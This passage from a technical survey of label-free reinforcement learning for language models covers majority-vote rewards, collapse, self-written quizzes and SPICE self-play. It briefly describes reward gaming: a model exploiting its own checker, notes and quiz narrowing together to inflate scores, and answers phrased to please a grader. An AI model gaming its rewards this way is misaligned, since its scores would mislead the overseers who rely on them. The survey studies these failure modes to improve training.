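where s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. A unanimous vote earns 0 and an even split earns 1. Five votes out of eight earn 0.75, whether the question is about the years of whale oil or the lighthouse stone. R-Zero also penalises questions whose wording resembles others in the batch, and trains the solver only on questions with intermediate agreement. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on maths benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning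 after three rounds, according to Huang and colleagues' project page.

### Sharpening

These results come from fairly short training runs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of TTRL's developers, examines what happens when training continues.

He and colleagues divide label-free rewards into intrinsic and external. An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own outputs, such as its confidence in one response or the agreement among several. An external reward can come from ordinary text, as when a model has to predict what a document says next, or from a check that is easier than the task itself, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. TTRL, self-certainty and R-Zero all use intrinsic rewards. He and colleagues list SEAL among the methods that get rewards from unlabelled text, although its rewards depended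 on human-written questions.

Their main theoretical claim is that intrinsic rewards sharpen the distribution of answers the model starts with. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. With a majority-vote reward, if p is the total probability of all responses that give the majority answer, a complete update would produce

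new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If the probability of "granite" starts at 0.625 and β is 1, it rises to 0.82, then 0.92, then 0.97. A real training step moves the probability only part of this way, but repeated steps lead towards a model that always answers "granite". He et al. extend the argument to confidence rewards.

The proof assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes, which is not always true in practice. On AMC, another maths competition, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with TTRL ended more than 20 points more accurate than its initial majority votes. It couldn't have done so by learning to repeat those votes, so training on some questions must have changed its answers to others.

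He and colleagues found signs of both effects with a confidence reward. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, its most probable answer went from wrong to right on two, from right to wrong on one, and did not change in correctness on the other 22. They also trained it on six problems for which the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two problems it had not trained on. Those two were favourable test cases, because training on them directly had also changed the model's answers from wrong to right.

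### Rise and fall

The larger experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, majority-vote training matched or exceeded training on the true answers. Later, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while accuracy fell.

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

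The majority-vote and self-certainty rewards failed gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy, which means next-token probabilities concentrated on a few tokens, led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text confidently.

He and colleagues attribute when a model collapses mainly to its prior, meaning how well its initial confidence tracks correctness. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a finetuned model of the same size as Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Batch size and the number of rollouts also changed the timing, but the order in which seven models collapsed in a further comparison stayed fairly stable. Models that lasted longer also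 tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR.

This led He and colleagues to propose using the collapse step to choose a model for reinforcement learning, which takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Checking that requires the true answers, although they say the measure needs none.

Training on a small dataset is less likely to cause collapse. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. The model never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems but consistently did with 512 or more. They suggest this is because a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half as much as with 512 problems. The reward is therefore better suited to TTRL's original purpose of adapting to one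 small benchmark than to training on a large dataset. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy on both that benchmark and AIME 2024 without a collapse.

Training on a small set also gave an odd result. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. The model can't have learned the correct solutions to those problems from the reward, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps the expected format. That would fit the format result in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

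The early evidence for external rewards comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own yes-or-no verdict on its solutions as the reward. Both did much better than with an entropy reward. The share of correct verdicts dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, then recovered and stayed above half while true performance kept improving.

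An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%. It worked with both checking prompts tested, while the base model worked with only one. This is encouraging, but a short program could check Countdown answers perfectly. The result doesn't show that a model can check its answer about the lighthouse stone, because without the passage it has nothing to check against.

### Attempts to get past the limit

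An obvious response is to ask a different model. Gorbett and Shirazi reward a response according to how probable it is under a separate, frozen verifier:

reward for a token = log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens), under the verifier

The main verifier was Gemma-3n-E4B-it, a Google model, and the models being trained had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Two other language models compared responses from before and after training on 805 open-ended prompts. The trained versions won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 71.4%, compared with 58.0% when the reward was based on its own confidence. A verifier with random weights produced 55.8%, so part of the gain didn't depend on the verifier's training.

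This stops the model from approving its own mistakes, but the verifier now limits what the model can learn. Larger verifiers generally gave better results, and the reward pulls the trained model towards answers to which the verifier assigns high probability. If Gemma assigns high probability to lighthouses being granite, the reward will favour "granite". Gorbett and Shirazi did not test long training runs, so they have not shown that the method avoids collapse.

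*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vote but reduces the effect of chance, since the same response can earn 1 or 0 depending on which other rollouts are sampled with it. The method generates 16 extra rollouts alongside the usual 16, forms up to 10,000 groups from the pool, and estimates each response's expected advantage across them. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 27.7% on eight benchmarks before training, 34.5% after training with TTRL, 37.1% with the new method, and 40.9% when rewarded using the true answers.

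Some competing methods improved and then collapsed during the same training run, so this one at least delays collapse. But the run was only 211 steps long, while He and colleagues' most stable setting lasted 1,000. Averaging over groups also can't correct an answer that is wrong in nearly all of them. Labels still influenced the results, because the researchers chose which saved version of the model to report by its accuracy on separate problems with known answers.

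In R-Zero, the questions can get worse as well as the answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base in *Questioning the Questions*. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 46.17% to 49.10% in round three, then fell to 34.60%. According to GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, 76.5% of the generated questions were valid in round one and only 39.5% in round five. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or similar faults. R-Zero's filter made this worse, as only 27.64% of the questions that passed it were valid. A question without a proper answer easily splits the vote, and R-Zero uses a split vote as the sign of the right level of difficulty.

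To test whether the invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The final score was 46.54% with the invalid questions and 49.91% with the repaired ones. The proposer also repeated itself. In round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample, because R-Zero's penalty for repetition is based on wording and did not catch the same task phrased differently.

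The R-Quest system first trains the solver to return "INVALID" for a faulty question, then penalises the proposer if more than half of the solver's responses to a question are "INVALID". A frozen copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others in its batch, and the proposer gets no difficulty reward if the question repeats a task from one of them. In round ten, R-Quest scored 51.92%, 17.32 points above R-Zero. It collapsed late in training without the validity check, but declined only mildly when the novelty check was removed.

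This is the strongest of the replies because the method kept working over a period in which the original collapsed. The best score in the first five rounds was 51.64%, however, and the next five raised it by only 0.28 points. In round ten the majority answer was correct for 54.69% of R-Quest's valid questions, compared with 2.06% for R-Zero, but the reward can still reinforce wrong answers on the rest. R-Quest seems to remove one cause of collapse without removing the limit on what a model can learn from majority votes. It also relies on GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the questions and wrote the reference answers for the solver's initial training. Every later round also uses some of that data.

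### No documents

None of these methods uses documents. This matters less in maths, where a model may know a technique but apply it unreliably, so that rewarding agreement makes it use the technique more often. But if the model has never seen the passage about Ruth Tarrant, it can only guess which stone she chose, and the vote will reward "basalt" only if the model already prefers that answer. Intrinsic rewards can't teach a model what a new text says, so SPICE, a later system, adds documents to this kind of self-play.

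People write the questions for TTRL and self-certainty, while a proposer model writes them in Self-Questioning Language Models and R-Zero. The reference is usually the most common answer, and the check is a simple comparison with it. Confidence rewards use no reference, and the programming version uses generated tests. Text contributes nothing to the reward. Human labels can affect which settings and saved versions of the model researchers choose, and both Gorbett and Shirazi's verifier and R-Quest's initial training data rely on stronger models.

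## Letting the model write the test while it can see the passage

Majority voting can't teach a model which stone Ruth Tarrant used, because the model answers without seeing the passage. If it could see the passage, it could write the question about the stone and copy "basalt" as the reference answer. Zweiger and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for SEAL's dependence on labels.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs SEAL's own loop with self-written tests as the reward. Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found none. The follow-ups change other parts of the system. Cheong and colleagues kept SQuAD's questions, and Lu and Kankanhalli used benchmarks that come with an automatic check. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) freezes SEAL's trained writer of self-edits. Self-written tests are needed because, as *SPA* (2026) points out, a model may have to absorb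 new material before anyone has decided what it will use the material for.

### Practising recall on self-written questions

The closest experiment is in *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at answering closed-book questions about documents it has just studied. SEAL instead uses reinforcement learning to improve the notes that a model trains on.

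They used self-written questions for LooGLE, a benchmark of documents that average more than 21,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prepares its own material from each training document:

1. It summarises chunks of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Recall tasks reverse the exercise by giving the summary and asking for the detailed text. Each chunk yields 16 examples.
2. It writes eight question-answer pairs for each smaller chunk of 128, 256 or 512 tokens. Six different prompts ask for a factual detail, a reason, a definition, a comparison, a list of steps, or the significance of something.

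This recipe yields about 2,500 question-answer pairs from a 21,000-token document, compared with about five for a SQuAD passage. The model trains first on the document, the summaries and the recall tasks, and then on question-answer pairs. It then trains with GRPO, where it sees only a question and gives five answers. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with the reference answer Qwen wrote.

Repeating the reinforcement learning for every new document would be slow, so Tang and colleagues extract its effect as a "skill vector" and reuse it:

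skill vector = weights after reinforcement learning − weights after finetuning

final weights = weights after finetuning on the new document + skill vector

Suppose a weight is 0.530 after finetuning on the training documents and 0.527 after reinforcement learning, so its entry in the skill vector is the difference, −0.003. If finetuning on a new document sets the same weight to 0.480, adding the skill vector changes it to 0.477. The subtraction is supposed to remove the facts in the training documents and leave only the ability to recall facts. To make this more likely, Tang and colleagues run a second round on different documents. They finetune the original model on those documents, add the first skill vector, continue with reinforcement learning, and subtract again.

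They tested the result on 50 other LooGLE documents, using the benchmark's own questions. Finetuning on summaries, recall tasks and self-written questions gave 30.1% accuracy. Adding the skill vector raised this to 35.0% after one round of five training documents and 38.1% after two. So practice on self-written questions helped the model answer questions it hadn't written, about documents not used in the reinforcement learning, though even the best version got more than 60% of the answers wrong.

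The skill vector also did nearly as well as reinforcement learning run on the test documents themselves. On the first ten documents, finetuning alone scored 32.9%, the skill vector 44.6%, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning 46.2%. Those 100 steps took 91 minutes per document on eight A100s, or about 12 GPU-hours. Adding the vector before finetuning on the new document, rather than after, gave only 36.5%, and finetuning the reinforcement-trained model directly gave 30.3%.

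Tang and colleagues explain the transfer by the directions of the weight updates. On LooGLE, the finetuning and reinforcement learning updates had a cosine similarity of −0.0018, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.031 for two finetuning updates on different documents. They conclude that facts and skills occupy separate directions in the weights. However, two reinforcement learning updates on different documents had a similarity of only 0.026, and one might expect them to be much more alike if both had taught the same portable skill. The improvement on new documents is better evidence of such a skill than these similarities are.

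### The comparison with SEAL

The same paper reports 56.9% on SQuAD, well above SEAL's 47.0%, but this result doesn't use self-written tests. For SQuAD, the questions and reference answers in the reinforcement learning are the ones that people wrote for the dataset. These are the percentages of correct answers when the model trains on one passage at a time, on 200 together, or on 2,067 together:

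| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
| Untrained model's implications plus skill vector | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

Tang and colleagues used much of SEAL's setup, including the base model (Qwen2.5-7B), the two rounds of 50 passages, and the training settings that had worked best for SEAL. They copied the other methods' scores from the SEAL paper, apparently its revised version, rather than rerunning those methods.

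The skill vector, though, comes from training directly on closed-book SQuAD questions, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers in both training and the final test. This training could improve the model's recall, but it could also teach the model to phrase answers in ways GPT-4.1 accepts. The advantage is large only for single passages. With 200 passages, it shrinks to half a point over SEAL, and GPT-4.1's implications do slightly better without any skill vector.

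One of the paper's examples suggests that phrasing matters. The question is what generally does not allow citizens to sue other citizens, and the reference answer is "Directives", a type of EU law. Despite an instruction to be concise, the model with the skill vector writes a whole paragraph. It mentions directives and adds that they often set higher standards than national laws. According to the passage, directives often set minimum standards, which countries may exceed. Tang and colleagues present the answer as a success, and it does contain the reference answer.

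A simple control would be to add the skill vector to a model that has never trained on the passage. Any improvement would have to come from better guessing or phrasing. Tang and colleagues don't report this control, so it is hard to say how much of the 17.2-point gain over the untrained model's implications comes from recalling the passage.

### Always preferring the answer with the document in view

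*Unlocking LLMs’ Self-Improvement Capacity with Autonomous Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the passage more simply. Its method, autonomous learning, has two stages. In the open-book stage, a model reads each document, writes a question and an answer, and finetunes on the pair. In the closed-book stage, it writes a new question and answer with the document in view, then answers the same question with the document hidden. Training favours the first answer over the second.

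The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each answer, let the shift be the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability at the start of the stage. The loss is then

loss = −log σ(β × (shift of open-book answer − shift of closed-book answer))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.01. At the start both shifts are 0, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises the first shift to 20 and lowers the second to −30, the loss falls to 0.47.

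Ji and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat on multiple-choice exams after it had studied related documents. For OpenBookQA these were 1,326 short science facts, and for the medical exams they were textbooks split into roughly 87,000 to 164,000 pieces. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | OpenBookQA | MedQA (English) | MedQA (Chinese) | Chinese pharmacist exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
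| None | 35.0 | 30.5 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| Next-token prediction on the documents | 37.0 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 30.4 |
| Open-book stage only | 40.0 | 32.4 | 51.4 | 40.5 |
| Both stages | 53.0 | 37.5 | 58.2 | 46.4 |

The closed-book stage added between 5 and 13 points on exams whose questions the system did not write. The method also improved two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all three exams tried. Some of the improvement is probably a general skill at answering questions, as with Tang and colleagues' vector. When the closed-book stage used only 30% of the documents, the OpenBookQA score was still 50.2%, and the medical scores fell by at most 1.3 points.

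Ji and colleagues' main results start from examples that GPT-4 wrote, 1,000 for OpenBookQA and 10,000 for each of the other domains, although they describe the method as independent of people and stronger models. When they had Llama write its own starting examples instead, it scored 51.4% on OpenBookQA, 36.7% on the English medical exam and 44.7% on the pharmacist exam. Using GPT-4's examples added less than two points on each.

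The method never checks whether the closed-book answer is wrong. Ji and colleagues give an example based on the sentence "An example of hunting is an otter cracking open clams with a rock". Asked how otters use tools, the model correctly answers, without seeing the document, that they crack open clams and other shellfish with rocks. Training still rejects this answer in favour of an open-book answer with the same content, so the model mostly learns differences in wording from the pair.

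When given a similar question after an epoch of this training, the model answers that otters place a fish on a rock to drain the water from it. Ji and colleagues offer this as an example of improvement, which is odd because it is plainly worse than the first answer. Still, one example doesn't outweigh the exam results.

### How a self-written quiz can go wrong

Suppose that SEAL's loop did use self-written tests, and that the model wrote these questions about the lighthouse passage:

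| Question | Model's reference answer |
|---|---|
| When did a storm destroy the Skerry Point lighthouse? | 1954 |
| What replaced oil in most lighthouse lamps? | Electricity |
| What crumbled in salt air? | The local sandstone |

Suppose the reference answer is that the storm destroyed the lighthouse, when it destroyed the keeper's cottage. If one self-edit repeats this mistake and another states the facts correctly, and they do equally well on the rest of the quiz, the false one gets the higher score. SEAL trains only on the best of five self-edits for each passage, so this one question could decide what the model learns to write.

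The model could answer its own question several more times with the passage in view and discard the question if the answers disagree with the reference answer. This would catch careless slips, but finding a misreading that the model makes every time would take a person or a stronger model. *KARL* (2026), which trains an agent on questions written from a collection of documents, drops questions that nearly all or almost none of the agent's attempts solve. A second agent then examines each remaining question-answer pair alongside the attempted solutions.

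Neither Tang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues describe a filter for wrong references. GPT-4.1 can't filter them out in Tang and colleagues' experiments, because their published grading prompts contain the question, the reference and the response, but not the passage. GPT-4.1 will therefore approve responses that repeat an error in the reference.

The model may write a question that can be answered without the passage. Most models already know, for example, that electricity replaced oil in lighthouse lamps. In SEAL's loop, a question about this mainly wastes effort, since every updated copy gets the same point and the ranking of the self-edits doesn't change. In autonomous learning, it can do harm, because the correct closed-book answer becomes the rejected one.

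Asking the question before the model trains on the passage would reveal the problem. Cheong and colleagues include this baseline in their reward, although their questions come from SQuAD:

normalised gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the gain is 0.5, because the update has fixed half of the errors. Ji and colleagues have the closed-book answers needed for a similar check, but use them only as examples to reject. Tang and colleagues rely on GRPO to neutralise questions that the model always gets right, but this doesn't neutralise the ones it can sometimes guess.

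The question "What crumbled in salt air?" copies the passage's wording almost exactly, so a model that has memorised the sentence can answer it without connecting sandstone to the lighthouse. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* reports that models whose knowledge has been edited with existing methods can recall a passage but cannot answer questions about its individual facts. A quiz full of copied sentences would reward this kind of learning, and so would a reward based on the loss.

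One can measure how many words each question shares with the passage, or ask every question in a second wording and compare the scores. Neither paper reports either check, but both use their prompts to try to prevent the problem. Tang and colleagues ask for questions about reasons and comparisons as well as facts, and require each question to name its subject instead of saying "this project". Ji and colleagues tell the model not to refer to the text and allow it to invent a scenario. However, each of Tang and colleagues' questions comes from at most 512 tokens, so none requires the model to connect distant parts of a document.

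The last failure can occur even if every question is sound. A model that writes both the notes and the quiz can score well by focusing both on the same few facts. For example, the notes might repeat that the lighthouse dates from 1871 and that its lamp went electric in 1902, and the quiz might cover only those two years. The updated model would get full marks without having learned anything about basalt. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this pattern without any intent to cheat, because the same weights produce the notes and the quiz, and narrow notes score best on a narrow quiz.

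A frozen copy of the model could write the quiz before the notes exist, which would at least stop the quiz and the notes from drifting together. Detecting the problem requires questions from another source. This matters for an exploratory experiment in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026). A model with 4 billion weights reads raw software documentation and writes programming tasks, an interpreter runs the programs to determine the correct answers, and the model trains on tasks it solves only some of the time. But the untrained version of the model also wrote the test questions, and the loop's own procedure graded the answers. A higher score could therefore come partly from familiarity with that kind of test, even though the interpreter guarantees that the answers to the training tasks are correct.

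Tang et al. and Ji et al. both evaluated their final models on questions from outside sources, which is the right measurement. Tang et al.'s test is especially useful because it also uses different documents. But neither experiment rewards the model for its choice of notes, so neither shows how badly this problem would affect SEAL's loop.

### What seeing the passage is worth

The question writer has an advantage because it can see the passage, not because it is more capable. Both roles can have the same weights, but the writer only has to find "basalt" in the second sentence, while the test taker has to remember it. In the earlier majority-vote example, one guess in eight was correct, but almost every answer would be correct if the model could see the passage.

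The advantage is the gap between open-book and closed-book accuracy. It shrinks as the model learns the passage, which is harmless because the quiz was meant to teach the passage. It also shrinks when the passage is too difficult for the model writing the questions. For example, if clause 14 of a contract cancels an exception to clause 6, a model that can't follow the exceptions may give the wrong answer to "Who pays if the delivery is late?", and may repeat that answer every time it rereads the contract. Discarding questions with inconsistent answers wouldn't remove this question.

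Such a model can still write questions with correct answers, for example "Which clause does clause 14 mention?", but those only require copying. On difficult text, the quiz therefore tends to contain wrong reference answers or questions that don't test understanding, and the scores may keep rising in either case. The best check is to measure the writer's open-book accuracy on a few questions of the kind that matter, but someone has to supply the answers.

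Ji and colleagues' results hint at this limit. When they gave the original Llama-2 model four retrieved passages for each question, its average on the Wikipedia question sets rose from 38.4% to 43.2%, but its score on the English medical exam fell from 30.5% to 26.2%. The search may have found the wrong passages, so this isn't a clean test of understanding. Still, access to a textbook evidently doesn't make a weak model reliable on medical exam questions. Autonomous learning raised the score on that exam anyway, perhaps because a question the model writes about a single passage is much easier to answer from that passage.

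In the LooGLE experiment and in autonomous learning, the model writes both the questions and the reference answers from facts in the text. GPT-4.1 checks the responses on LooGLE. Autonomous learning has no checking step and treats the open-book answer as the better one. It can also run without GPT-4's starting examples. Tang and colleagues chose which saved versions of the model to use by their accuracy on five other LooGLE documents, so the benchmark's labels probably influenced their result.

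## SPICE: one copy reads the document, the other answers without it

SPICE (Self-Play in Corpus Environments), which Meta released in October 2025, uses documents to train a model to reason, whereas a self-written quiz can help a model remember the document behind it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wanted a steady supply of hard questions, and they used documents because self-play without them tends to produce repetitive questions and wrong answers.

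### Two roles and two rewards

The same weights play both roles. As the Challenger, the model reads a document and writes a question with a reference answer. As the Reasoner, it sees only the question. For each document, training goes like this:

1. A program draws a segment of up to 5,992 tokens from the corpus.
2. The Challenger decides whether the segment suits a multiple-choice question with four options or a free-form question, whose answer must be a number, an expression or a short phrase. It makes many attempts at writing one, and the program keeps a sample of eight.
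3. The Reasoner answers each well-formed question eight times, and a rule compares each answer with the reference.
4. The share of correct answers determines the Challenger's reward for that question. The program also picks one well-formed question at random, and the Reasoner trains on its eight answers to it.

The Reasoner's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The Challenger's reward for a well-formed question depends on the pass rate p:

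Challenger reward = exp(−(p × (1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The product p × (1 − p) is the variance of the Reasoner's scores. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are correct, which makes the reward exp(0), or 1. With seven correct answers out of eight, the variance is 0.109 and the reward is exp(−0.99), or 0.37. With eight out of eight, the reward is 0.04. A malformed question gets a reward of −0.1.

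R-Zero also favours questions that split the solver's answers evenly. Absolute Zero, another self-play system, favours hard ones. In Absolute Zero the model writes coding tasks and a Python interpreter runs the code to find the correct answers, so the system needs neither documents nor votes. Its question writer earns 1 − p, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. The three formulas treat the same results quite differently:

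| Correct answers out of 8 | SPICE | R-Zero's formula | Absolute Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Each role has its own baseline:

Challenger advantage = reward − mean reward of the Challenger's attempts on that document

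Reasoner advantage = reward − mean reward of the Reasoner's answers to that question

If the two roles shared a baseline, the Challenger's high reward for an ideal question would raise the baseline for the Reasoner, which gets only half of such questions right. Suppose the Challenger makes four attempts at a question on the lighthouse passage. The Reasoner answers the first question correctly four times out of eight, the second seven times and the third eight times, while the fourth is malformed. The Challenger's rewards are 1.0, 0.37, 0.04 and −0.1. Subtracting their mean of 0.33 gives advantages of +0.67, +0.04, −0.29 and −0.43.

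Neither formula divides by the standard deviation, so neither gives lopsided groups the extra weight that GRPO does. When one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +0.875, compared with +2.65 in GRPO.

### Results and reruns

Liu and colleagues trained four base models for 640 iterations on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half general. They then averaged each model's scores on seven maths benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks:

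| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Fixed stronger Challenger | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

The stronger Challenger was Qwen3-32B-Instruct, which wrote questions from documents but received no training. SPICE beat this setup by 1.9 to 4.2 points, so a question writer that adapts to the Reasoner seems to help more than a larger one that doesn't. Freezing SPICE's own Challenger also slowed the Reasoner's improvement. *CasePlay* (2026), a later system for medical case reports, measured the effect more clearly, gaining 3.1 points when it trained its question writer and 0.1 when it didn't.

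In that comparison, self-play without documents gave Qwen3-4B 4.9 of the 8.1 points it gained with them. The base model scored 35.8%, rising to 40.7% without documents and 43.9% with them.

Some of the published figures need checking. For OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's eleven benchmark scores equal the best baseline score to the first decimal place, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. An ablation that uses Absolute Zero's reward in SPICE has the same eleven scores as the Absolute Zero baseline, which is a different system that uses no documents. Liu and colleagues also report that mixing the two kinds of document gives a better average than maths documents alone, 44.9 against 43.2, but the scores they list for maths documents average 45.0. Similarly, they report an average of 43.7 for free-form questions alone, but the listed scores average 45.1. These could all be mistakes in compiling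 the tables, but they make outside reruns more valuable than usual.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, reimplemented SPICE from its paper because Meta had not released the code. They trained it on maths documents only, for 50 iterations. It still beat R-Zero on all four models, but by 0.5 to 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 to 5.4 in Meta's results. On Qwen3-4B, SPICE scored 41.8 and R-Zero 40.6. The shorter training and the lack of general documents could explain the smaller lead. Li and colleagues were also comparing SPICE with their own system, which finds its documents on the open web and scored 43.1.

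*CasePlay* reran SPICE on 4,281 case reports, starting from models that had already had some supervised finetuning on medical questions. That finetuning alone raised Qwen3-8B from 41.0% to 63.1% on seven medically related benchmarks, and SPICE then raised it only to 63.7%. SPICE added more to two smaller models, 2.8 and 1.7 points. Some of its gain on base models without finetuning may therefore come from simply learning how to answer exam questions, which a little finetuning would also teach.

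### What the model gets from the documents

The subject of the documents affects the scores. When Liu and colleagues used only the general documents, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.0 on the general reasoning benchmarks and 44.4 on maths. With only the maths documents, it averaged 29.8 on general reasoning and 53.4 on maths. Question format explains some of this difference, because the general benchmarks are multiple choice. With both kinds of document, the model averaged 35.7 on general reasoning when trained only on multiple-choice questions and 31.8 when trained only on free-form questions.

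The medical results are the best evidence that documents add something self-play lacks. Li and colleagues trained their version of SPICE on medical papers and tested it on three medical exams. Qwen3-8B scored 40.2% before training, 45.1% after R-Zero and 53.1% after SPICE. SPICE's eight-point lead over R-Zero was much wider than in maths, but with Qwen3-4B the lead was only half a point. The scores also come from the best saved version of each model, and SPICE's practice on multiple-choice questions probably helped on the multiple-choice exams.

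None of these experiments shows that a model absorbed its documents. Liu and colleagues never gave the finished models a closed-book test on the 20,000 documents, because they wanted to improve reasoning in general. The training also doesn't include next-token prediction on the text. Each document comes up only a few times and supplies one question for the Reasoner each time. Tang and colleagues, who did want the model to remember its documents, generated thousands of questions for a long document.

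The Challenger's reward even discourages questions about unfamiliar facts. If the Challenger asks who built the Skerry Point lighthouse, the Reasoner will fail all eight attempts, so the Challenger earns 0.04 and the Reasoner learns nothing. If the question offers four names, a Reasoner that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time. The Challenger then earns 0.68 on average, and the lucky guesses teach the Reasoner to prefer the correct answer, "Ruth Tarrant". So SPICE could teach a new fact through multiple choice, but its reward doesn't distinguish questions that require reasoning from those the Reasoner sometimes gets right by luck.

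### Do documents keep the answers true?

Liu and colleagues argue that documents prevent the errors that build up in ordinary self-play, because the reference answers come from real text. They say the Challenger extracts each answer directly from the document. If it did only that, as with the question about the lighthouse stone, wrong reference answers would be rare.

But the Challenger's prompts tell it to avoid directly stated facts and to combine information from several places. One of the paper's examples uses a passage about the scale of the solar system. At step 50, the Challenger asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives. At step 480, it invented an alien planet whose moon, the size of ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. The reference answer, 149,600,000 km, does appear in the passage, as the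 distance from the Earth to the Sun. It is correct for the alien star only if the Challenger got the proportions right. In this case it did, since

374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149,700,000

where the other two numbers are the diameters of the Sun and the Moon in kilometres. The passage guarantees those diameters, but the model has to supply the reasoning, and it can make mistakes there as it would without a document. The prompts do ask the Challenger to solve its own question as a check, but this relies on the same model.

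A question with a 50% pass rate can still contain such mistakes. *KARL*, a system from the software company Databricks that also trains on questions written from documents, gives an example. One question asked for the difference between the number of Diamond Awards (for very high record sales) held by the record holder and the number held by the artist who broke the Beatles' record. Both descriptions fit Garth Brooks, so the literal answer is 0, but the reference answer was 3, his nine awards minus the Beatles' six. Four of eight attempts answered 3 and the other four answered 0, so SPICE's formula would have given this question the maximum reward.

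The other question was which of four companies had a first chief executive who was not a founder and was appointed by an early investor. The reference answer was Tesla, which is wrong, and seven of the eight attempts correctly answered Apple. In SPICE, the Challenger would have earned 0.37 for this question. The single "Tesla" response would have had an advantage of +0.875, and each "Apple" response −0.125.

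Faulty questions also make it harder to interpret SPICE's evidence that its Challenger improves. Liu and colleagues tested a fixed Reasoner, saved at step 200, on questions from later Challengers. Its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%, which they attribute to harder questions. A growing share of ambiguous or wrong questions would also lower the pass rate, and in R-Zero the share of valid questions did fall sharply over the rounds. The reverse test is more reassuring, because later Reasoners raised the pass rate on a fixed Challenger's questions from 55% to 85%, which would be difficult if many of the reference answers were wrong.

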